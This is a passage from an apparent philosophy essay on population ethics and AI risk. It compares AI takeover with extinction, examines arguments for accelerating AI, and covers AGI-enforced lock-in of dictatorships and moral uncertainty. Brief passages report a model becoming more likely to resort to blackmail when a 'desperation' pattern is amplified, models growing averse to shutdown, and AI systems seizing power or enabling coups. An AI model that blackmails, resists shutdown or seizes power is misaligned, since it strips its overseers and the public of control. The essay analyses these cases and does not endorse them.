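The presentist loss is 80 whatever the value of q, because the successors do not exist yet. That figure assumes that a takeover kills everyone. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people now alive in expectation, with about a 25% chance of literal extinction. The presentist loss from deaths alone would then be 40. On the total view, a few billion survivors would make little difference, since AI systems would control the future either way.

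### Dying out and no longer existing

The two parts of the formula match a distinction that Torres (2025) draws in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. "Going Extinct" is the process in which people suffer and die, and "Being Extinct" is the lasting state in which there are no people. The 80 measures the harm of the process, and the rest of the formula measures what is lost afterwards.

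On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad. Suppose a superintelligence used good arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and humanity died out over 120 years. Equivalence views imply that nothing bad would have happened, while further-loss views, which include the total view, imply that it would still be a tragedy. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without people, although most of them condemn killing anyone to achieve this.

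Torres mostly accepts an equivalence view but still wants to prevent extinction, because a violent extinction would kill more people than any other disaster could. People who knew everything was ending might also feel a despair that ordinary disasters do not cause, since nobody could tell them that life would go on.

On a further-loss view, it matters which losses AI successors could prevent. The successors could probably finish humanity's scientific projects, and they might preserve the memory of the dead. If they could act for moral reasons, the universe would still contain moral agents. But they could not continue human friendships or family life, so a person who values those for their own sake would still count a loss even if q were 1.

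Torres also warns that agreement on preventing "human extinction" can be superficial. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Greaves and MacAskill count non-biological descendants as human if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. On these definitions, a superintelligence could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction.

### Barnett's case for accelerating AI

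Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, calls AI takeover a "catastrophe of replacement". A takeover would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but a civilisation from Earth could still spread through space. Barnett concludes that the argument in *Astronomical Waste* does not apply, and that we should weigh the danger to living people against the benefits AI could bring them, such as faster medical progress. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die during the longer delay.

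These judgements make sense if q is 1. In the illustration, a billion deaths reduce welfare by 10 billion units, while cutting the risk by one point is worth only 0.8 billion to the living. A one-year delay reduces welfare by about 1 billion units, and a ten-point cut is worth 8 billion. But on the total view, even the ten-year delay is worthwhile if q is below about 0.99.

A commenter called Denkenberger similarly replied to Barnett that the far future can be left out of the comparison only if AI systems and humans would use it almost exactly equally well, and that this is very unlikely. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover today might only postpone the loss of human control, perhaps by a period that is tiny in astronomical terms. Denkenberger agreed that humans will probably lose control eventually, but said that the stakes remain enormous unless that loss is certain.

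To test Barnett's answer, let d be the chance that preventing a takeover now would secure the human-run future permanently. In the illustration, the gain from the ten-year delay is then

0.01 × (80 + d × (1 − q) × 100,000)

With q at 0.5, the delay is worth the loss of 10 if d is above about 2%. With the 10^23 future lives Barnett mentions, a d of one in a billion would be more than enough. Barnett's answer therefore works only for someone who is almost certain humans will lose control anyway, or who refuses to let small chances of huge futures decide the matter.

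Barnett does refuse, arguing that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years. We would not start a war for its supposed benefits in the distant future, and Barnett thinks AI policy should be no different. This is a reasonable doubt about any precise estimate of d or q, but it also applies to Barnett's own expectation that AI systems would build a civilisation and settle space. Someone who knows nothing about the far future has no grounds for thinking that q is close to 1.

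Some extinctions caused by AI would leave no successors. Another commenter, Toby Tremlett, gave the example of people using AI to make a biological weapon before AI systems could keep running without humans. Once the power stations failed, the AI systems would stop too, and the loss would be the same as if an asteroid had caused the extinction.

Barnett also argues that technology powerful enough to destroy humanity could just as easily cure ageing. Even if it could do either, that does not make the two outcomes equally likely. As one commenter objected, curing ageing is a narrow goal, whereas an AI could destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing almost any goal on a large enough scale.

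### Is the usual case for delay biased towards humans?

Barnett's other argument, set out in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* and repeated in 2025, is that the usual case for delaying AI relies on an unstated preference for the human species. The argument has four steps:

- The total view gives equal weight to equal welfare, whichever species or machine has it.
- AI systems that replaced us would probably be conscious. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, and most theories explain it by how a system processes information, which a computer could also do.
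- These systems might be as likely as humans to create good lives. They would learn human moral concepts from their training data, and few humans want to fill the universe with happy beings. When people do bring other conscious creatures into existence, it is mostly to use them, for example as meat.
- The total view therefore gives no clear reason to prefer human control. Anyone who would let billions of living people die early to preserve it must value the species for its own sake.

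The first step is correct, and people who hold the total view often overlook it. The last step needs more argument. The post's example of what a preference for the species would justify is delaying a cure for ageing by 100 years to cut extinction risk by one percentage point. But in the illustration, someone who holds the total view and has no attachment to the species would accept this trade whenever q is below 0.92, even if the delay deprived living people of all their welfare. Only someone who wants the delay while believing that q is close to 1 must be relying on something other than the total view.

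A worthwhile successor to humanity need not be biological. Many people would welcome AI successors that shared their values but reject human descendants who enjoyed cruelty.

### Reasons to think q is low or negative

AI successors might have no experiences, and so no welfare on most theories. Or their experiences might be too unlike ours to compare, for example if each system felt something only briefly while completing a task. If there is a 50% chance that they have no experiences, and q would otherwise be 1, the expected value of q is 0.5.

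It is also unclear how to count copies. On the total view, a trillion identical happy minds are a trillion times as good as one. *Eigenism* (2026) rejects this. It argues that individuals matter most when they bring something irreplaceable to a community, so mass-produced minds add relatively little. On that view, q could be low even if every AI system were happy.

A conscious civilisation might also do little of value with its resources. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argues that comparing AI systems to corporations is just as accurate as comparing them to children, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe to maximise something like profit. The post replies that the systems might enjoy reaching even such an arbitrary goal, as a person can enjoy owning a luxury watch.

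This reply shows that q could be above 0, but enjoyment that arises as a by-product may be a small part of the enjoyment that is possible. Suppose that creating good lives deliberately yields 100 times as much welfare from the same computing power as creating them by accident. If humans devoted a tenth of their resources to this and AI systems devoted none, the human-run future would be worth 10.9 times as much as the AI-run future, and q would be about 0.09. If the AI systems also devoted a tenth, q would be 1. The third step of Barnett's argument therefore depends less on how the average person behaves than on whether a minority would deliberately create good lives, and whether any AI systems would do the same.

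Few people have published guesses about q. In the comments on *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that AI systems that took over might achieve 10% to 30% of the value of a human-run future. If so, on the total view, a takeover would still be 70% to 90% as bad as an asteroid. Barnett's rough figure was 15%, although it partly reflected an attachment to people and communities that exist today.

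Negative values of q are possible because AI systems might suffer or create other minds that do. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median expert put the chance that such systems are possible at 90%. Most expected the total welfare of these systems to be neutral or positive ten years after the first one appears, but 20% expected it to be negative. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably includes too many people who find digital minds plausible.

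The survey gives only weak evidence about q, because its questions did not cover a world that AI systems had taken over. Several of the experts' reasons for pessimism were about humans neglecting digital minds, exploiting them or failing to protect them in law. These dangers lower the value of a human-run future, and some of them would be smaller if AI systems were in charge. The experts also cited suffering during training, which could continue whether humans or AI systems were in charge.

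### Keeping the decision open

Uncertainty about q is a reason to keep humans in control for now, even for someone whose best estimate of q is 1. Suppose q is equally likely to be 0 or 2. A takeover today then has an expected value of 1, the same as a human-run future. But if people keep control until they know q, they can hand over the future if q is 2 and keep it if q is 0, which has an expected value of 1.5.

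This argument assumes that people could learn the answer and would act on it. Waiting would also lead to more deaths if AI would have brought medical advances, which is why Bostrom's model for people now alive usually favours a short delay. A permanent human dictatorship could prevent the choice as firmly as an AI takeover, so the argument also supports preventing lasting oppression.

It also allows for a deliberate transfer of power. Forethought argues that we should worry about the wrong kind of handoff to AI systems, not handoff itself. It prefers systems that reason carefully about ethics to ones that copy present human values. If that is right, the main alternative to an AI takeover may be a future run by AI systems that people have chosen, and q should measure the takeover against that future.

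### Evidence that would change estimates of q

To estimate q, we would need to know whether AI systems have valenced states, which feel good or bad. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams 2026) reviews the main experiments. Ren and colleagues showed language models pairs of conversations, presented as though the models had taken part in them, and asked which had made them happier. Across 56 models, the answers were reasonably consistent, and more so for larger models. Sofroniew and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, found patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponded to 171 emotions. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to resort to blackmail.

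Williams argues that these results do not yet show even the functional equivalent of feelings. Asking a model which conversation made it happier assumes that it can be happy, and may lead it to role-play being happy. Claude also used the same patterns for its own apparent emotions as for those of users and fictional characters, so the patterns may be closer to beliefs about who feels what than to feelings.

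Gilg and colleagues provide stronger evidence about preferences. They found an internal signal that tracked how much a model favoured a task, and strengthening it could make the model choose tasks it would otherwise have avoided. But the method had no effect in a larger model, and the preferences changed when a model adopted a different persona. A model could also have preferences without feeling anything.

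Williams suggests a further test, using a signal that Han and colleagues found in a model they had trained to navigate a maze. The signal seems to track how well the model is doing at its task. If it responded the same way when the model was shown someone else succeeding or failing, it would be less likely to be the model's own feeling. If it tracked only the model's own success, that would make it somewhat more likely that AI successors could have welfare.

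Other work supports the same caution. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) traces how information about pain and pleasure affects a model's decisions, but does not claim that this settles whether the model is sentient. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) mentions an experiment in which models trained to claim to be conscious also became more negative about being shut down, although the training data did not include that attitude. A model's expressed dislike of shutdown is therefore weak evidence that shutdown would harm it.

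*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) recommends studying valence instead of consciousness, on the grounds that the question of consciousness is intractable. Valence is also more useful for estimating q, because learning that AI systems were conscious would not tell us whether their lives were good or bad, and therefore whether q was positive or negative.

Evidence about the values of AI systems matters at least as much, because those systems would decide which other minds to create. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that today's AI systems meet human moral standards better than people do. But q depends on the systems that would seize power, and the same essay notes that a takeover would be evidence that developers had failed to give those systems the values they intended.

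For example, suppose there is a 90% chance that developers build systems with good values, and that such systems have a 1% chance of seizing power, while systems with bad values have a 50% chance. If a takeover happens, the chance that the systems responsible have good values is only about 15%. Tests showing that most models behave well would therefore raise q very little. Studying the models that do try to gain power in experiments, and what they would use that power for, would be more informative.

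## Second point of dispute: how good the future is likely to be if humanity survives

Two people who hold the total view and agree about AI successors can still disagree about whether preventing extinction should come first, because they may expect different futures if humanity survives. If that future would probably be close to the best we could achieve, the main task is to prevent extinction. If it would probably be mediocre, improving it could be worth more than making survival more likely. If it could easily contain more suffering than happiness, survival might not be worth promoting.

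### When quality matters more than survival

In the two formulas given earlier, raising the chance of survival by ΔS adds ΔS × V, and raising the quality of surviving futures by ΔV adds S × ΔV, where S is the chance of survival and V is the value of a surviving future as a share of the best feasible one. One percentage point of quality is therefore worth S/V times as much as one percentage point of survival, which makes it worth more whenever S is greater than V. Under the same condition, perfecting every surviving future, which gains S × (1 − V), is worth more than removing all risk to survival, which gains (1 − S) × V.

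MacAskill thinks V is far below S. The first three rows of the next table use the figures in *Better Futures*, and the last two are illustrations.

| S | V | Gain from removing all risk to survival | Gain from perfecting surviving futures | Value of a point of quality, in points of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 8 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90% | 19 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98% | 99 |
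| 80% | 80% | 16% | 16% | 1 |
| 50% | 90% | 45% | 5% | 0.6 |

On the first row's figures, raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating every risk to survival. Work on survival would still take priority if raising the chance of survival by one percentage point took less than an eighth of the effort of raising the value of surviving futures by one point. MacAskill thinks that value is probably harder to raise, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are about equally important.

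### Why a surviving future might fall far short

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays together, define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a near-best future as one at least 90% as good as that. They reject what they call the "easy eutopia" view, on which a wide range of futures would be near-best even if nobody aimed for one. They argue that the range of near-best futures is narrow and that future people are unlikely to home in on it.

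A near-best future is a narrow target if the value of a future is the product of several factors, because doing badly on one then reduces the value of doing well on the others. Suppose the factors are how much of space people settle, how many minds live there, how long the civilisation lasts, how happy each life is and how well people treat digital minds. A society that did 63% as well as possible on each of the five would have a future worth about 10% of the best possible one.

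Most people imagine utopia as a society like ours without its worst flaws and with plenty of the things we want now. MacAskill thinks that utopia may be far closer in value to today's world than to the best feasible future.

Whether that is right depends on how value grows with resources. MacAskill described a "Common-sense Eutopia" in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. In this future, a very large and happy population lives in the solar system for five billion years, without war and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. About 10^22 stars are within reach, so a civilisation could be more than 10^22 times as big. On the total view, Common-sense Eutopia therefore achieves less than one part in 10^22 of the possible value.

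MacAskill finds this hard to believe. The total view also implies that we should give up a guaranteed Common-sense Eutopia for a 10% chance of a society 20 times as large and a 90% chance of extinction. If value instead has an upper limit, Common-sense Eutopia might already be more than halfway to it. V could then be higher than S, and preventing extinction would take priority.

The total view is the theory people most often use to argue for prioritizing extinction risk, but an ordinary good future also falls furthest short of its potential under this view. Someone who holds it can avoid MacAskill's conclusion by expecting our descendants to use most of their resources to create good lives, or by doubting that we can do much to influence how they use those resources.

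### Whether another civilisation would take our place

The formulas assign zero value to the future if humanity goes extinct. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) challenges this assumption. It estimates that if humans died out but most other mammals did not, there would be a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation, since Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If no other species did, it puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of space at around 50%.

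Together these figures give a 75% chance that somebody takes our place. If the replacements would on average be as good as our descendants, preventing extinction is worth 75% less than the formula implies. With S at 80% and V at 10%, a one-point increase in V is then worth 32 times as much as a one-point increase in S, instead of eight times. Even with V at 90%, it is worth 3.6 times as much.

Both probabilities are guesses. In the symposium, Mogensen found it plausible that a culture that accumulates technology evolved by an accident that would not happen again. Tyler John, who advises philanthropists, pointed out that we have some influence over what humans do in the future and none over what aliens do. This gives us a reason to prefer human survival, but only if we expect to use that influence well.

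If AI systems killed everyone, they would probably occupy the space themselves, and the loss would depend on the value of their civilisation, the q of the previous section. Some people work only on survival because they think it hopeless to predict how good an inhabited future will be. Forethought argues that they have no grounds for calling an AI takeover bad in the long run, since that requires judging that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. If they can make that judgement, Forethought sees no strong reason why they could not also compare a world dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. They could reply that human-run futures resemble each other much more than they resemble AI-run ones, but that reply fails if human-run futures also differ enormously in value, as MacAskill and Moorhouse believe.

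### The Existential Choices debate

The symposium was part of the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, which ran from 17 to 23 March 2025. In *Discussion Thread*, Tremlett (2025) asked users whether the next available person or donor would do more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction or by increasing the value of futures where "we" survive. Users marked on a scale how much they agreed or disagreed that reducing the chance of extinction should come first.

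"We" meant intelligent life originating on Earth, so a takeover by AI systems that killed every human counted as survival. Many voters found this confusing. William Kiely ignored the definition and agreed fairly strongly that preventing extinction should come first. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought AI risks deserved the most attention, but he followed the definition, counted work on them as improving the future, and voted the other way. Since people with similar priorities could vote on opposite sides, the votes are poor evidence of what voters wanted to fund.

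MacAskill divided the options into four: making sure there is any future at all, making human-run futures better, making AI-run futures better, and making human-run futures more likely. Most AI safety work belongs to the last group.

The importance of the first option depends on the chance that intelligent life dies out completely. Moorhouse thought it was much less than 1% this century. MacAskill guessed 1% to 5%, counting disasters after which intelligent life would never re-evolve on Earth. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global pause in AI development, expects misaligned AI to destroy the biosphere and to have no moral value itself, and so put the chance at about 90% unless governments enforce a ban on superintelligence. On MacAskill's figures, S is at least 95%, so raising the quality of the future by one point is worth more than raising S by one point, unless the future is already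 nearly perfect. On Colbourn's figure, S is about 10%, so raising S is worth more if a surviving future would be worth more than 10% of the best.

MacAskill's main argument for working on quality was that few other people will. The value the US government places on a life implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed all of them, and MacAskill expects more of this money to become available as the dangers become obvious. By contrast, almost nobody cares how our descendants use resources outside the solar system. Christopher Clay and Tremlett doubted the trillion-dollar figure, since officials use the value of a life to choose between much smaller projects. Another voter noted that nearly every political movement tries to improve the future. Derek Shiller answered that these movements mostly assume the world will keep working as it has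 for the past 50 years, and that far fewer people are preparing for a time when AI can do most human work.

Many of those who favoured preventing extinction did so because they saw no reliable way to improve the future. Tremlett added that visions of the future which seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad today, whereas most moral theories recommend avoiding extinction. MacAskill replied that work on AI takeover also looked hopeless a decade or so ago, but research and new organisations have since made it practical. This one success shows that a neglected field can become useful, but it is little evidence of how often that happens.

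John, who is on MacAskill's side, objected that attempts to change the long-run future are roughly power grabs by people with a certain set of values. Ozzie Gooen similarly argued that if utilitarians secure another 5% of the universe for their aims, everyone else has 5% less. This objection applies to efforts to spread a particular ideal, but much less to preventing dictatorship, since almost everyone would lose under a dictatorship.

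Forum user jackva thought the whole debate was unhelpful because few projects clearly serve only one of the two aims, preventing extinction and improving the future. That is true of much AI safety work, although which aim matters more still affects some choices. Another participant, OscarD, suggested that AI control techniques look especially promising if the main worry is extinction, and that work on the rights of digital minds looks better if the main worry is a bad future.

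### How a regime could become permanent

Lasting oppression is the clearest example of how the future could go badly even if humanity survives, but its priority depends on whether it would really last. In the symposium, Mogensen pointed out that extinction is permanent, while the effects of better values and institutions may fade unless some event fixes them in place. MacAskill agreed that the case for improving values and institutions depends on such "lock-in", and thought lock-in quite a bit more likely this century than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely.

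Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what human minds can, would make lock-in technically possible for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Forethought summarises how a dominant government could do it:

- It trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce a constitution, which can be as detailed as the government likes.
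- It builds every military and police machine to obey that constitution and to stop anyone from building machines that do not.
- It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
- It reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions still have the same goal, as if the US Supreme Court could ask James Madison what the Constitution meant.

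Rulers might also avoid dying. Forethought imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Later generations need not be a threat either, because a regime that could design its subjects could make them approve of it, and would then have no need to spy on them.

If the subjects of such a regime were contented, then on the total view their lives might be quite good, and most of the loss would lie in better lives that the regime never allowed anyone to create. But Forethought warns that the people most likely to become dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and might torture their enemies for entertainment. A dictator would also hear fewer arguments against their moral views, so those views would be less likely to improve.

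The regime would also need protection from foreign rivals. It could get this by dominating the world, which rapid AI progress could make easier by turning a small lead into an overwhelming one. Alternatively, if space settlement made defence much easier than attack, each power could keep the star systems it settled first, and a dictatorship might hold its share of space forever without conquering anyone.

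A small group could seize power through what Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call an AI-enabled coup. Coups normally need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. If AI systems did those jobs, a leader who controlled the systems would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

The regime could become permanent in stages. Forethought describes a government that is secure for ten years, uses them to become secure for another 20, and uses those to gain another 40. Suppose each period is twice as long as the last, and the chance of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each one after that. The government then has about an 81% chance of never falling. If the chance stays at 10% in every period, the government almost certainly falls eventually, but it has a 6% chance of lasting more than a billion years. By contrast, a government with a constant 1% chance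 of collapse each year lasts a century on average.

These differences strongly affect priorities. The earlier illustration assumed a permanent regime. On the total view, work against mild oppression then took priority over work against extinction if it was more than 1.25 times as effective. If a new dictatorship has only a 10% chance of becoming permanent and otherwise falls within a few centuries, that threshold rises to 12.5. If the dictatorship is sure to fall after a thousand years and humanity then flourishes for a billion years, the threshold is 1.25 million.

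Nobody has a well-founded estimate of the probability of a permanent dictatorship. Forethought expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future will be, and thinks most of that reduction will come from causes other than extinction or AI takeover. But this figure covers lasting good institutions as well as bad ones, so it is not the probability of a permanent dictatorship.

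The scheme also might not work. It requires an AGI that reliably keeps the goal its makers gave it, and Colbourn argued in the symposium that nobody has shown this to be possible for superintelligence. If Colbourn is right, a would-be dictator would probably lose control to the AI, and the danger would be AI takeover instead of oppression. A dictator who did keep control might still choose to give up power. There is also little historical evidence for deliberate lock-in. Forethought's best example is the US Constitution, which has preserved some of its framers' values for over two centuries, but many other attempts failed, and two centuries is very short compared with a million years.

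Still, there can be a case for working on oppression even if it is unlikely to be permanent. On the total view, a new global dictatorship with a 10% chance of being permanent would be about 8% as bad in expectation as extinction. Preventing it could take priority if it were much more likely than extinction or much easier to stop.

### Whether the future would be better than nothing

So far we have assumed that V is positive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that it is, and therefore that reducing extinction risk does good in expectation. They think our descendants will mostly want what people today would want after careful reflection, including the welfare of sentient beings, and will have the technology to achieve it. They also give three reasons to reduce extinction risk for people who give extra weight to suffering. Our descendants might relieve suffering that already exists in nature or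 on other planets. If we die out, other civilisations might settle space and treat sentient beings worse. And work against extinction often reduces the risk of other catastrophes and encourages countries to cooperate.

The point about other civilisations has the opposite effect to Forethought's. Extinction is less of a loss if the civilisations that replace us would be as good as us, but if they would be cruel, human survival is more valuable, even on a theory that regards human expansion into space as bad.

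Good intentions may not be enough, however. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to soon reduce the suffering humans cause would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was about to expand. Digital minds may seem even less like us than farm animals do. A very good future may also need many things to go right, whereas a few failures may be enough to produce a terrible one. Suppose a great future worth 100 requires five independent conditions, each with a 70% chance of being met. The chance of meeting all five is only 17%. If there is also a 20% chance of a future worth -100, and every other outcome is worth about zero, the expected value is about -3.

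The total view also implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion, that a future containing great suffering can still be good if it contains enough small benefits. Take a world of 10 billion people at welfare +100. On the total view, a world of 20 billion people at -100 is better if it also contains a little over 30 trillion people at +0.1. Many people who can accept the original Repugnant Conclusion find this harder to accept. One response is to give suffering more weight. To allow for moral uncertainty, MacAskill counts suffering about four to ten times as heavily as happiness, so the future is good overall only if it contains at least that many times more happiness than suffering. Even with this weighting, he suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than preventing s-risks, partly because s-risks are hard to reduce and partly because people will probably create suffering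 less often than they miss chances to create happiness.

Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, doubts that anyone can know whether the future's value is positive or negative. Forecasts become unreliable within a few years. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 20-year study, experts' political and economic predictions were little better than chance five years ahead, and the IMF's main economic forecasts go only two years ahead. Kruus argues that we may know nothing about welfare in a million years. In that case, every possible utopia has an equally likely dystopia to match it, and the expected value of the distant future is zero.

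This evidence is about predicting particular events, which is harder than predicting whether people will get what they want. Nobody knows which films people will watch in 2100, but they will probably choose ones they enjoy. Kruus replies that animals and digital minds may account for much of the future's welfare, and they might have little choice about how they live. That reply supports serious doubt about whether the future will be good or bad overall, but it falls well short of showing that the two are equally likely.

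To show what total ignorance would mean, Kruus adapts the estimate for pandemic prevention that Thorstad also revised, in which $250 billion reduces the risk of extinction from pandemics by 1% of its current level. The original estimate counts 10^16 future years of life. If the distant future has an expected value of zero, the count falls to about 50 years for each of the eight billion people now alive, or 4 × 10^11 years in total. Kruus's published costs for this case are too low by a factor of 99, because they correspond to a 99% cut in the risk instead of the model's 1%. The next table uses 1% throughout.

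| Expected extinction-level pandemics per century | Cost per year of life if future lives are good | Cost if the distant future is worth zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.13 to $0.50 | $3,125 to $12,500 |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $450,000 to $1.25 million |
| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,560 | $780,000 to $39 million |

The best global health charities, at about $100 per year of life, are at least 31 times as cost-effective as pandemic prevention in every case in the last column.

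Kruus then asks how optimistic someone must be for pandemic prevention to compete with the charities again. In this version, possible futures range evenly from ones where every life is good to ones where every life is bad, and p is the chance that good lives outnumber bad ones. Kruus concludes that prevention beats the charities on most of the estimates once p reaches 50.1%, which would make the case for it very robust. With the 1% cut in risk, p must be about 81%.

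The same method gives a different result for AI. For example, take Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, and suppose the whole risk is extinction with no AI successors. If the distant future is worth zero, the money saves 80,000 lives at $12,500 each, about three times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. With 10^14 future lives at stake, AI work beats bed nets if p is above about 50.02% but does more harm than good if p is below 49.99%. Nobody can estimate p that precisely, so anyone who multiplies probabilities by values in this way must treat slight optimism or pessimism about the future as decisive.

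Some people accept that they cannot tell whether V is positive or negative. When a voter in the debate said they had no idea which side was right, DiGiovanni called this the most honest answer from an impartial point of view. Others turn to work whose value does not depend on the sign of V. If V is zero, extra survival has no value under the first formula, but a better future still has value under the second. In the earlier illustration, V is zero on the total view if survival leads to harsh oppression with 83% probability and to flourishing with 17% probability. With an 80% chance of survival, moving one percentage point of probability from harsh oppression to flourishing would be worth 961 billion units of welfare. That is almost as much as preventing one percentage point of extinction risk would be worth if survival guaranteed a flourishing future.

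Kruus is more pessimistic and thinks that only s-risks still matter on an astronomical scale if the future's expected value is zero. The example shows that this is too narrow, since harsh oppression need not be an s-risk. But someone totally ignorant about the distant future could not know that preventing a dictatorship now would leave people better off in a million years. Lock-in would make this easier to know. Long-range forecasts fail because societies keep changing, so a regime that could stop those changes would make its subjects' future much more predictable.

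## Third point of dispute: what to do when unsure which theory is right

Every theory of population ethics faces a serious objection, so few people can be certain that theirs is correct. Someone might give the total view a 30% chance of being true, a person-affecting view 50% and a suffering-focused view 20%. If these theories recommend different AI policies, that person still has to choose a policy, because AI development will continue while philosophers disagree.

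The most widely discussed rule treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. For each theory, multiply the value of an option on that theory by one's credence in the theory, meaning the probability one gives it of being true. The sum is the option's expected moral value:

EMV(A) = C1 × V1(A) + C2 × V2(A) + ...

Here C1 is one's credence in the first theory, and V1(A) is the value of option A if that theory is true.

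A simpler rule is to follow whichever theory seems most likely. *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future* (Rozendal, 2019) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Jenny has 51% credence in one theory and 49% in another. Option A is worth 100 on the first theory and -100 on the second, option B is worth -100 and 100, and option C is worth 99 on both. If Jenny follows the likelier theory, she picks A, which is only one unit better than C if the first theory is right and carries a 49% risk of doing something terrible. The expected moral values are 2 for A, -2 for B and 99 for C.

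### Comparing stakes across theories

Adding up values makes sense only if the theories measure value in the same unit, and it is unclear what that unit could be. In an example from Greaves and Ord, population A has four people with an average welfare of 50, and population B has 16 people with an average of 25. On the total view, B is better by 200. On the average view, A is better by 25. With equal credence in the two views, B's expected value is higher by 87.5. But someone could multiply every value on the average view by a million without changing any of its judgements, and A's expected value would then be higher by about 12.5 million.

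Philosophers have proposed several ways to fix the scale:

- **Shared judgements:** the total view and presentism agree about how good it is to improve the health of someone alive today, so a unit of welfare for a living person can have the same value on both.
- **Equal influence:** one can rescale the theories so that their values are equally spread out, which stops any of them from dominating just because its numbers are large.
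- **A universal scale:** each theory may come in many versions that rank outcomes identically but differ in how much is at stake, and one needs a credence in each version.

Greaves and Ord also mention a more permissive position, on which people must choose some scale but no rule determines which. Sceptics think all comparisons of value between theories are meaningless. If they are right, nobody can calculate expected moral value.

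### Why the total view wins in large populations

Greaves and Ord show that, for some important choices, the scale used to compare theories stops mattering once enough people are involved. If someone has any credence in the total view, then with a large enough population, the option that is best on that view also has the highest expected moral value, even if most of the other theories favour the opposite choice.

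They compare the total view with the average view, presentism, necessitarianism and two "variable value" views, on which each additional person adds less value than the one before. They consider only how good outcomes are, not rights or duties. They also require each theory to rank all outcomes without cycles, to measure how much better one outcome is than another, and to give an outcome the same value whether or not it actually happens.

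In their first scenario, we can add one person whose life is good but below the average. On the total view, this adds the same value however many other people there are. On the average view it is bad, because it lowers the average, but the drop shrinks towards zero as the population grows. On presentism and necessitarianism it makes no difference. In a large enough population, therefore, only the total view's reason for adding the person has any noticeable weight.

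In the second scenario, as in an early AI launch, a risky action would make the present generation slightly better off but might cause extinction. On the total view, the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of future people. The expected gain has an upper limit on every theory that favours taking the risk, so the loss outweighs it if there would be enough future people. Greaves and Ord model extinction as the absence of later generations, with no harm to people already alive, so their model omits the reason living people have to be cautious about AI for their own sake.

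In the third scenario, people make sacrifices to settle other planets. Under presentism and necessitarianism, this is a loss only as large as the sacrifice, whereas the gain under the total view grows with every new settlement.

This result needs refining because critical-level views also have stakes that grow without limit. Greaves and Ord show that credences in several such views act like a single credence in one view. For example, 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with critical level c have the same effect as 50% credence in a view with critical level c/5. This usually changes little, since future lives would probably be well above the combined level.

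However, it could matter for lasting oppression. If someone splits their credence equally between the total view and a view with a critical level of 5, the combined critical level is 2.5. Under the mild oppression in the earlier illustration, each life has a welfare of 2, which is below the combined level, so a long enough future like this has lower expected moral value than extinction.

### Whether real populations are large enough

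Greaves and Ord test their result with rough numbers, using shared judgements to set the scale. They assume that humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people in each century, and that the present generation could reduce the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare. The sacrifice equals the welfare of seven million lives, and the expected gain is 700 million lives. The net benefit on the total view is therefore 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view, so someone should support the sacrifice if their credence in the total view is more than about 1% of their credence in the person-affecting one.

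In the space settlement example, people lower their quality of life by 10% for a century to settle 100,000 planets. Each settlement has a tenth of Earth's population, lasts 200,000 years and offers lives half as good as those on Earth. The ratio is then about 100 million to one.

An illustrative AI decision gives a similar result. Suppose a delay would cost people now alive 10^11 life-years, or 12.5 years each, even after counting the benefit of their own greater safety. It would also lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, with 10^20 future lives at stake. If each future life is cautiously counted as only one life-year, the delay gains 10^18 life-years on the total view. Someone with one-in-a-million credence in the total view and the rest in presentism should weight this gain by a millionth, which leaves 10^12 life-years, ten times the cost to the living. The delay is worthwhile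 at any credence in the total view above one in ten million.

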